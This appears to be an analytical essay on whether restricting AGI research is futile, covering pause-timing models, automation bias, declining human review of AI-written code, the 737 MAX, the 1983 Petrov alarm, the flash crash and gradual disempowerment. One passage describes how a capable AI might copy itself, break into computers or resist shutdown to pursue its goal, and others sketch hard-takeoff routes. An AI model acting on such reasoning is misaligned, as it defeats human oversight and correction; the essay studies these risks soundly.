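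Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts all the AI risk at a single moment, the launch. If the risk of launching today is *p*₀, the risk of launching after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of safety progress. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying of disease and old age that a successful superintelligence might cure. Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives:

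*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1 in 40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the logarithm is not positive, the best date is today.

If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is nearly nine years, and the risk at launch is still 32 per cent. If safety work removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little and an immediate launch is best under the formula. If it removes 50 per cent a year, a delay of just under four years is enough. So a long delay may not be worthwhile when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. These results depend on counting only the interests of existing people and on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years.

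### Early or late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system instead of only its predecessors. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it. The AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down is more valuable later, because haste is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with the research.

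In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the beginning, since whatever researchers learn then protects every later model. A one-year pause that moves research compute into safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Gan also tries a case in which, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive but half the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best starting date moves to the tenth month, but waiting until then improves the result by only about three percentage points.

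The disagreement comes down to different guesses about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which none of these papers measures. But carelessness is a reason to be wary of relying on a late pause, between building a system and deploying it. Bostrom writes that the value of safety testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers let the results affect deployment, and the futility argument assumes that many people would not. A late pause therefore works only if somebody can keep the system out of their hands, whereas preventing it from being built does not require its future operators to wait for test results.

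The calculation of 26 per cent also assumes that a five-year delay lasts the full five years, but it might end early. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), considers two countries that agree to stop while their computing power keeps growing. The more computing power they have, the less time either would need to reach the frozen frontier in a secret project.

### If the hazard does not fall

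In the simple delay model, people eventually become good enough at managing AI for the hazard to approach zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explores a less hopeful case, in which faster economic growth from transformative AI raises the yearly risk of extinction. In one version, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year if consumption grows exponentially. In another, the hazard rises and then levels off.

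If either pattern continued indefinitely, a fixed delay would only postpone extinction. Restriction could still make extinction less likely if people used the time to find a way to reduce the hazard, or if they never built the system. The optimistic result in the delay table therefore depends on learning before the system arrives and on the assumption that the hazard decays afterward.

### Differences in scale

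P is the probability of a catastrophe, but catastrophes vary in size. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of catastrophic risks. Gan's 75 per cent is the probability of permanently losing control over AI, while Bostrom's launch risk is the probability of human extinction, so neither can be compared directly with a probability that includes smaller disasters.

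The difference matters for the futility argument because restriction could reduce the size of a catastrophe without changing P. Suppose P is 20 per cent with or without restriction. Without restriction, half of the possible catastrophes would kill all eight billion people and the rest would kill ten million. With restriction, operators use weaker AI, so only one catastrophe in ten would kill everyone and the rest would still kill ten million. Expected deaths fall from about 800 million to about 160 million.

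## How readily people give critical systems to untested AI

Marvin Minsky dismissed horror stories about AI because he found it "pretty hard to see why anybody would install" the technology widely before testing it thoroughly. He would presumably have put *c*, the probability that somebody carelessly hands a critical system to a dangerous AI, close to zero. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his remark from the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a collection of four opinion pieces. Minsky died in January 2016, years before companies began selling AI agents that plan and carry out work on their own.

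Premise 2 of the futility argument can be true even though, as Minsky rightly said, hardly anyone installs a system without testing it. The premise requires only that people will rely on AI after less testing than the possible harm calls for. Some may do so because they trust the AI too much, and others because they don't have enough time to check it.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means following a machine despite contrary evidence. For example, a grid controller might disconnect a power line because the AI recommends it, even though her own instruments show that the line is healthy. Complacency means no longer checking the machine, as when the controller stops looking at her instruments after the AI has been right all winter. A louder alarm might correct her complacency, but it would do little against automation bias, because a controller with that bias has already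 seen the evidence and discounted it.

Complacency can seem reasonable from day to day. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes 50 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A controller who takes two minutes to check each one spends 100 minutes a day checking and finds a dangerous recommendation about every 200 days. If she stops checking, she will probably notice no difference for months. The problem can get worse as the AI improves, because she has less reason to look for errors as they become rarer.

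Both habits concern people who supervise a machine, whereas managers usually decide whether to buy it. The habits still matter here because organizations often rely on human supervision instead of testing. A utility may install an AI system it does not fully understand and argue that its controllers will catch any mistakes. If the controllers approve whatever the AI recommends, the AI runs the grid in practice, although nobody decided that it should.

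### The evacuation robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a well-known experiment on automation bias, used a fake fire to test whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Each volunteer first followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot straight there for some volunteers, and for others steered it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice.

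The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, through a doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

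Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports on experiments with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Some took part in exploratory variations instead of the main experiment. In one variation, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken down, but they still followed it when the alarm went off. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room that had no visible exit and was partly blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

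All 26 people followed the robot, so even with such a small sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 89 per cent of similar people would do so in the same situation. For people who had seen the robot perform badly, as 13 of the participants had, the figure is at least 79 per cent.

But the situation was artificial. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that participants may have sensed they were in no real danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspected that time pressure led people to treat the robot as an authority figure. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate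 Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper on the same line of research, acknowledges that the team had left many factors unexplored. The team turned to virtual reality partly because physical emergencies are so difficult to stage.

The experiment is a reason to doubt that human supervisors will reliably catch an AI's errors in a crisis. A controller in the first minutes of a blackout is in a somewhat similar position to the volunteers, since she has to act quickly and has a machine's advice on what to do. But the experiment is not much evidence that managers will buy an untested system, because a utility's board may take a year to choose a supplier.

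### Supervising AI that writes software

The best records of how people supervise current AI come from software development. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

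The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The way the company checked its code changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
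| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI reviewed them.

Reviewers hardly became lazier. A typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI were no less likely to receive a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. Human review became sparser mainly because there was too much to review,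 and the company's measure of success did not record the loss.

It is less clear whether this did any damage. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, often because it was faulty, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-written code than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss unnoticed defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Supporters of the futility argument can therefore cite a decline in review but not in quality, though these limited measures don't show that the new arrangement is safe.

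This was a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and enthusiastic management. Other studies suggest that the decline in review is more widespread, though not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent for the others, some of which may have involved AI that left no trace.

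In open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Newcomers usually wait longer for approval than core members, but with AI-assisted work the pattern reversed, and contributions from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These findings could both hold if people skip reviewing many AI-written changes but examine the rest closely.

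Less review is not always careless, since many changes could do only minor harm and a developer can often undo a bad one within minutes. The studies do not separate these changes from changes to software that critical systems depend on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, unlike most software development, a regulator has to approve a new design before anyone can use it commercially. The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. It had an automatic system called MCAS, which was conventional software rather than AI, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

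A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to transfer their existing 737 pilots without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

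The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they approved the aircraft. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash happened within five months of the first.

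This fits poorly with Minsky's view, because the aircraft had undergone years of testing. Boeing and the FAA had still not adequately assessed what would happen if a single sensor failed and the crew reacted slowly. The airlines bought a certified aircraft from an experienced manufacturer and had little reason to suspect it, so they were not reckless operators. A grid operator could similarly buy a certified AI and hand over its network in good faith, although the tests behind the certificate were inadequate. Commercial pressure on the supplier can then have the same effect as carelessness by the buyer.

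What happened afterward supports Minsky better. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months, and Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020. People in aviation did learn, but only after accidents, and these were far smaller than a catastrophe. Engineers could also read MCAS's code and trace exactly what it did after a false sensor reading, which they cannot do with the weights of a large AI model.

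### How far companies have gone

Companies are giving AI more to do, but mostly outside critical systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

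The shares are much lower within individual business functions. Twelve per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Manufacturing is probably the closest of these to a power grid, because a mistake there can break machinery or injure someone.

The survey did not ask how thoroughly companies had tested their agents, so it measures how eager they are to use AI, not how careless they are. Its results hint that a company can be eager without being careless. About 6 per cent of respondents said that AI had significantly benefited their organisation and contributed at least 5 per cent of its profit. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions, but they were also much more likely to report work on preventing unauthorised or unintended actions. However, companies that are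 proud of their AI may exaggerate their precautions.

Nearly a third of respondents also said that their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. This was most common in technology and healthcare, followed by professional services and energy and materials. A hospital or energy company that builds its own software cannot rely on a vendor's testing or other customers' experience, so more depends on its own review. If its reviewers are as overloaded as those in the study by He and colleagues, AI-written code that nobody has read could end up in places where errors are dangerous. Tinkoff and colleagues do not say what these programs do, and many may handle only routine tasks such as invoicing.

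### Official guidance for critical sectors

In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switchgear. They advised energy companies, water companies and other operators to consider whether they need AI at all, to test it before relying on it, to keep people responsible for safety, and to have a way to continue operating if the AI fails.

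Such guidance shows what officials consider prudent. It is weaker evidence of what operators do, because it is voluntary and the agencies did not publish how many operators follow it. It could even be a sign that the agencies expected some operators to be less careful without it.

Rules are stricter in health. In the United States, companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling AI that analyses medical scans for diagnosis. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. Manufacturers got most of these devices to market by showing they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which often requires no new clinical trial. Patients therefore get some protection from untested AI, but less than the word "authorised" may suggest. A chatbot that summarises a patient's notes may not need authorisation.

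In defence, a Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 called for realistic testing of autonomous weapons before anyone fields them, and for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a survey in which a slight majority of AI researchers considered the US military the institution most likely to produce harmful AI. Those who thought the danger relatively low pointed out that the military has experience with security problems and is very reluctant to develop technologies that could backfire. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that past behaviour is no reason to pay less attention to a group. That seems too dismissive, because a record of caution with other dangerous technologies is at least some evidence of how the military will handle the next one.

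### Where people hold back

Critical systems may get AI later than offices do, partly because of certification and partly because of ordinary organisational inertia. Tinkoff and colleagues observe that companies adopt AI more slowly than the technology advances, because they can absorb only so much change. About one respondent in five also said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

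Slow adoption gives people time to find faults, but it is not the same as caution. A company that delays because its data are disorganized or the system is too expensive may go ahead as soon as that problem is solved. The delay makes the eventual handover less careless only if the operator uses the time for testing.

The clearest case of deliberate restraint concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 the US Congress included a policy statement in its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

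None of this is a binding treaty, and China and the United States did not agree on any way to verify compliance. Still, the leaders of these rival powers, who disagree about most military questions, both said publicly that a machine should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of the futility argument who cite nuclear command as a likely place for careless handover have to explain why leaders would abandon a position that serves their own interests so well, since a president who lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up the most important power of the office.

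However, the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that warn of an incoming attack, interpret satellite images or suggest options. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning that an AI had helped to produce. The president would still formally make the decision, but automation bias could make it little more than an approval of the AI's output. Volunteers in the main evacuation experiment were also free to ignore the machine, but none did. Presidents have trained advisers and several independent sources of information, which the volunteers lacked, but it is uncertain how much these would help under such pressure.

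### Incentives and the number of operators

People's willingness to rely on poorly tested AI differs greatly between these sectors, and incentives explain much of the difference. The software company rewarded its developers for output, could usually undo their mistakes and needed no outside approval. Boeing did need approval, but it stood to earn more if that came quickly and without new training requirements, and it did much of the checking itself. With nuclear weapons, cutting a test short brings in no sales, although fear of being slower than an enemy could also create pressure to do so.

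Power and water companies fall somewhere in between. The public blames them for every failure and gives them little credit for adopting a technology first, so they have good reason to be patient. But they may also be short of staff and under pressure to cut costs. There is little direct evidence on how thoroughly they test AI, and findings about software companies, which have been easier to study, may not apply to them.

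However, premise 2 can be true even if most operators are careful, especially in a sector with many operators. In the model of careless handover, *c* is the probability that *somebody* hands over a critical system. Suppose there are 200 large utilities, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so carelessly. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. If each of the nine states with nuclear weapons had the same 1 per cent chance, the figure would be only 9 per cent.

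In practice, utilities' decisions are correlated, because they buy from the same suppliers, answer to the same regulators and copy each other. This lowers the chance that at least one of them is careless, since a good regulator can enforce safe practice at all of them. But if a bad system is not caught, many utilities may install it at about the same time. That is more dangerous, because one utility's blackout is very unlikely to kill ten million people, while the same fault in 200 networks might come much closer to killing that many.

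## Whether weaker AI would cause the catastrophe anyway

According to the futility argument, careless handover would cause a catastrophe whether or not AGI research is restricted. This can be true only if AI weaker than AGI is dangerous enough to cause one, since operators would have nothing more capable after a successful restriction.

Weaker AI includes both narrow programs that do one job, such as placing orders on a stock exchange, and frontier models that can do many. People have relied on narrow programs in critical systems for decades but on general models for only a few years, so most of the historical evidence concerns narrow programs.

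### Bundy on "dumb" machines

*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, not too smart. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks of intelligence as having many dimensions, and the AI systems he describes are excellent in one small area and useless elsewhere. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play any other game, or even move the pieces on a physical board. People who see a machine do something difficult tend to assume it is clever in other ways too, and then trust it with work it can't do well. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its expertise.

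This is close to careless handover, but Bundy expects it to harm individuals rather than humanity. His main exception is a dumb machine with the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States came close to this in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. Satellites would have detected Soviet missiles at launch, and lasers would have destroyed them within seconds, too fast for any human to take part in the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists warned that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Scientists at the British Ministry of Defence privately agreed, and the American government later scaled the project back.

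Bundy's argument therefore supports applying premise 4 of the futility argument to nuclear weapons, but not to most other critical systems. It also includes a case where people recognised that a handover would be reckless and did not go through with it.

A letter in Communications of the ACM, which had published Bundy's article, objected that his four examples of successful AI gave too limited a picture of the field. The objection is stronger now that a single model can write software, summarise medical notes and do mathematics. Bundy predicted that AI's areas of competence would widen and its areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing. If he is right, broader AI could make misplaced trust more common, because operators would see it succeed in more areas before it failed in their own.

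### The 1983 false alarm

In the same year as Reagan's proposal, a Soviet warning system made the kind of mistake that Bundy feared. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a command centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. The system's satellites looked for infrared light from rocket engines. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* explains that near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with a satellite and the American missile fields, making clouds reflect sunlight like mirrors. The computers mistook the glare for launches.

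Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false. He knew that the system was new and unreliable, and he reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", as the Arms Control Association quotes him. The Arms Control Association reports that he then refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but the British policy institute Chatham House writes that he passed it on as a false alarm.

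The automation only produced a warning, and Petrov's judgement stopped it from going further. According to Chatham House, if he had reported the warning as a real attack, his superiors could have issued a preliminary command to ready the chain of command for a launch order. Somebody would still have had to give that order. Podvig (2025) writes that the Soviet Union centralised control over the use of nuclear weapons from the start. Some accounts describe a Soviet policy of launching on warning, but the country had structured its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. It is therefore doubtful that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, although he removed one way it could have started.

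Another false alarm reached Russia's president. On 25 January 1995, a research rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked on Russian radar like the start of an American attack. Boris Yeltsin said it had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, but he did not order a launch.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how many decisions people hand over to software. If a program had replaced only Petrov and forwarded every alarm, several people could still have prevented a launch, but a few reflections from clouds might have started a war if software had controlled every step. That software would not have needed to be intelligent, so a ban on AGI research would not prevent such an accident.

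More capable AI might even be safer in this role. Petrov relied on general knowledge of how wars begin, which the warning system lacked. But his reasoning only worked because the false alarm showed only a few missiles. If it had shown 500, he would have had much less reason to doubt it, and so would an AI that reasoned as he did.

### The flash crash

In September 2010, two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published an account of the flash crash of 6 May. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

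High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. Share indices that had already lost more than 4 per cent that day fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes. Some shares sold for one cent. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused.

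An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered, with most shares back near their earlier values within about 15 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Without the pause, prices might have fallen further and forced indebted investors to sell, which could have spread the losses to banks. Bundy took the crash as evidence that society is at risk when secret, extremely fast rival programs run its financial system. But the exchange could have closed for the day, and it is hard to see how an afternoon's losses would have killed ten million people. Deaths on that scale would probably have taken a long worldwide depression, which governments would have had months to fight.

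A simple automatic rule stopped the crash, so protection does not always depend on someone like Petrov being on duty. But someone has to install the safeguard beforehand, and careless operators may not. The damage was also unusually easy to undo because trades could be cancelled, whereas the deaths of hospital patients in a blackout cannot be reversed.

### How harm depends on capability

Most failures of narrow systems are easier to contain than a missile alarm. Errors in a program that forecasts electricity demand may cause a blackout in one region. Controllers will notice the blackout, and they can disconnect the program and balance the network by hand, provided they have kept the skills and equipment to do so. Neither the forecasting program nor the software in the flash crash could devise a way to evade its operators' control.

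However, narrow failures can spread widely. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Slammer, a tiny computer worm without any intelligence that infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. But administrators could remove it by restarting a machine and prevent reinfection by installing a security update, and the worm could not adapt.

A failure that would stay contained in a narrow AI could spread further in a more general one. Suppose an AI agent runs a power network, buys electricity from neighbouring companies and writes its own control software. A mistaken goal could affect all three activities, and human operators who corrected its trading might overlook a change in its code. If the agent also worked faster, they would have less time to react.

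A capable AI might also resist correction. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument that an AI could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and kept running. An AI that understood this might copy itself, break into other computers or try to prevent a shutdown, even if nobody had designed it to do so. Blay Whitby, a philosopher they cite as a sceptic, thinks an AGI would have no particular motive to act against people. But the argument doesn't require hostility, because an AI whose only goal was to keep the grid stable could still treat a shutdown as an obstacle. It does require an AI that can make plans and is good enough at carrying them out, so further research matters more here than it does for the missile alarm.

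### Two routes to catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two routes by which AGI could lead to catastrophe. In one, people gradually come to depend on AGIs, which do more and more of the work because they are cheaper or better at it, and make a growing share of the decisions. Eventually the AGIs become too difficult to replace, even if they stop serving human purposes.

The other route is a sudden discontinuity, in which AGIs quickly become far more numerous or intelligent. A breakthrough might allow an AGI to run on much less hardware, so that existing computers could run thousands or millions of copies. AGIs might design faster chips, run on them and then design the next generation even sooner. Or an AGI might improve its own software, which would make it better at further improvements. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a hard takeoff if AGI takes effective control of the world within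 a few years or less. In a soft takeoff, people have time to interact with the systems and correct mistakes.

Early progress can be deceptively slow. If AI automates half of the research, people still take as long as before to do the other half, so research can at most double in speed. If people are needed for only 1 per cent of the work, research could go about a hundred times as fast. A soft takeoff could therefore become a hard one after years in which nothing alarming had happened.

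Successful restriction would prevent a sudden catastrophe of this kind, because every version of it requires someone to create an AGI first. The restriction would need to stop people from using existing models to continue the research. It would also have to last, since computer chips could accumulate in the meantime and make a later breakthrough more abrupt. How much risk this removes is debatable. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, pointed out that there were no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. If self-improvement soon runs into limits, a sudden jump in capability is less likely, so restriction removes less risk.

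Restricting AGI research would only partly block the gradual route, which begins with ordinary automation. Companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they already had. But Sotala and Yampolskiy expect this process to run into bottlenecks, because the remaining jobs require more adaptability than narrow systems have. An AGI could do those jobs too. Without one, society might become heavily dependent on machines but would still need many people.

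### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of society through a long series of handovers to AI, each of which seemed sensible at the time. A company might let an AI choose its investments, a newspaper might let one select its stories, and a ministry might let one draft its laws.

The catastrophe could happen even if every handover were careful. Each system could pass thorough tests and do what its owner intended, but testing systems one at a time would not reveal their combined effect on society. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions.

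People would lose influence as institutions came to need them less. Governments currently rely on taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to listen to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen. It could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction, since people need many resources to flourish. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

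*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces one such path, in which widespread use of capable AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Restricting research would be a poor substitute for those policies if the models already on sale could displace most workers.

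Critics doubt that people would let the process continue. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse. The sociological and historical evidence he reviews suggests that people would also resist, organise and change course. They might do so before the harm arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money while it is still solvent. But resistance would not guarantee safety, because Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology.

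Other critics argue that somebody would remain in charge. If AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders will still receive the profits and political leaders will still be able to give orders. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group would keep it. Defenders of the theory reply that ownership protects people less than it seems to. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. Formal authority can also become empty, as it largely has for the British monarch, in whose name the government still acts. The critics answer that kings noticed when they were losing power, and that Charles I fought a civil war over his and was executed.

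Most of humanity would lose control whether a few people ended up in charge or nobody did. The disagreement matters more for prevention, because limiting the concentration of power might be enough if the critics are right.

### If research stopped today

Existing models could cause some of this. McKinsey's survey suggests that companies have only begun to use them. Adoption would continue for years even without new research. Today's models can already produce huge numbers of political messages and draft legislation for officials too busy to read it closely. They could also take over a lot of office work.

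As Jedlička summarises it, the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues involves AI surpassing human experts across many interconnected domains. If research stopped before then, employers would still need people for most physical work and for problems that the models could not handle. Bundy similarly expected people to coordinate a collection of narrow systems and deal with unusual cases. Workers who can strike and taxpayers the state depends on keep some of their power. So existing models could probably weaken people's influence considerably, but they are unlikely to make people unnecessary.

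Jedlička also discusses a milder scenario, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that would depend less on further research. In it, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until a crisis causes it to collapse. None of these harms requires AGI. However, it is uncertain whether existing AI would cause enough of them at once, and societies have survived severe propaganda and mass unemployment before.

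### Which catastrophes restriction would leave

The table sorts the main possible catastrophes by whether AI that exists in late 2026 could be enough to cause them. The entries are judgements, since none of these catastrophes has happened.

| Catastrophe | Is existing technology enough? | What restriction would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false alarm in a fully automated system | Yes, even simple software would be | Nothing |
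| Simultaneous failure of many power networks | Possibly, if they share a fault and cannot return to manual control | Leave much of the risk, but prevent failures that only a more capable AI could cause |
| Collapse after years of accumulated social damage | Possibly, but other causes would have to contribute | Slow the damage, at most |
| Complete gradual disempowerment | Probably not | Prevent most of it, while people remain necessary |
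| An AI that people cannot shut down | Uncertain for the most capable models, more likely for future ones | Prevent the cases that need greater ability |
| Sudden discontinuity | No, it requires further progress | Prevent it for as long as the restriction holds |

An automated nuclear launch is clearly a background risk, but governments have rejected that handover more firmly than any other. Supporters of the futility argument therefore have to rely largely on infrastructure failures and slow social damage. Weaker AI could cause both, but for the argument to work, they would have to be about as likely and as destructive as everything that further research could add. The flash crash and the 1983 alarm are not good evidence for that, because people or simple safeguards contained both.

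The division also depends on when the restriction begins, because the danger from any model released before then becomes part of the background risk. So even if the futility argument is wrong about a restriction that starts now, it could be right about the same restriction starting five years later.

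## How caution in research could reduce careless deployment

Operators can hand control of a critical system only to an AI that someone has built and supplied. Researchers and developers influence both steps, so their caution could make careless handovers rarer or less harmful even if operators never became more careful. Caution could keep dangerous systems off the market, give people more time to test, spread careful habits to users, or let developers withhold or limit a release.

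### Fewer dangerous systems to hand over

If nobody trains an AI that can resist a shutdown, no grid operator can install one. In the model of careless handover, a restriction on training such systems lowers *a*, the probability that a dangerous system becomes available, however careless the operator is. But it only helps if whatever the operator buys instead is less dangerous. The restriction also has to cover the abilities that would be dangerous in the operator's hands. A rule against training models that know how to make biological weapons would not stop an operator from buying a model that can rewrite a grid's control software.

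When a model is restricted, people can quickly turn to a substitute, as they did at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (RL) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The number of chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

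If both percentages are relative to the level before the new rules, the restriction cut work on Astra-class models, the kind that worried OpenAI, from about a quarter of the chips to about a tenth, but cut training overall by only about 2 per cent. This was one week at one company, and the researchers were choosing which model to train, not which to use in a control room. Still, an operator could switch models just as easily, so the benefit of a restriction depends on how much safer the replacement is.

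### More time to test

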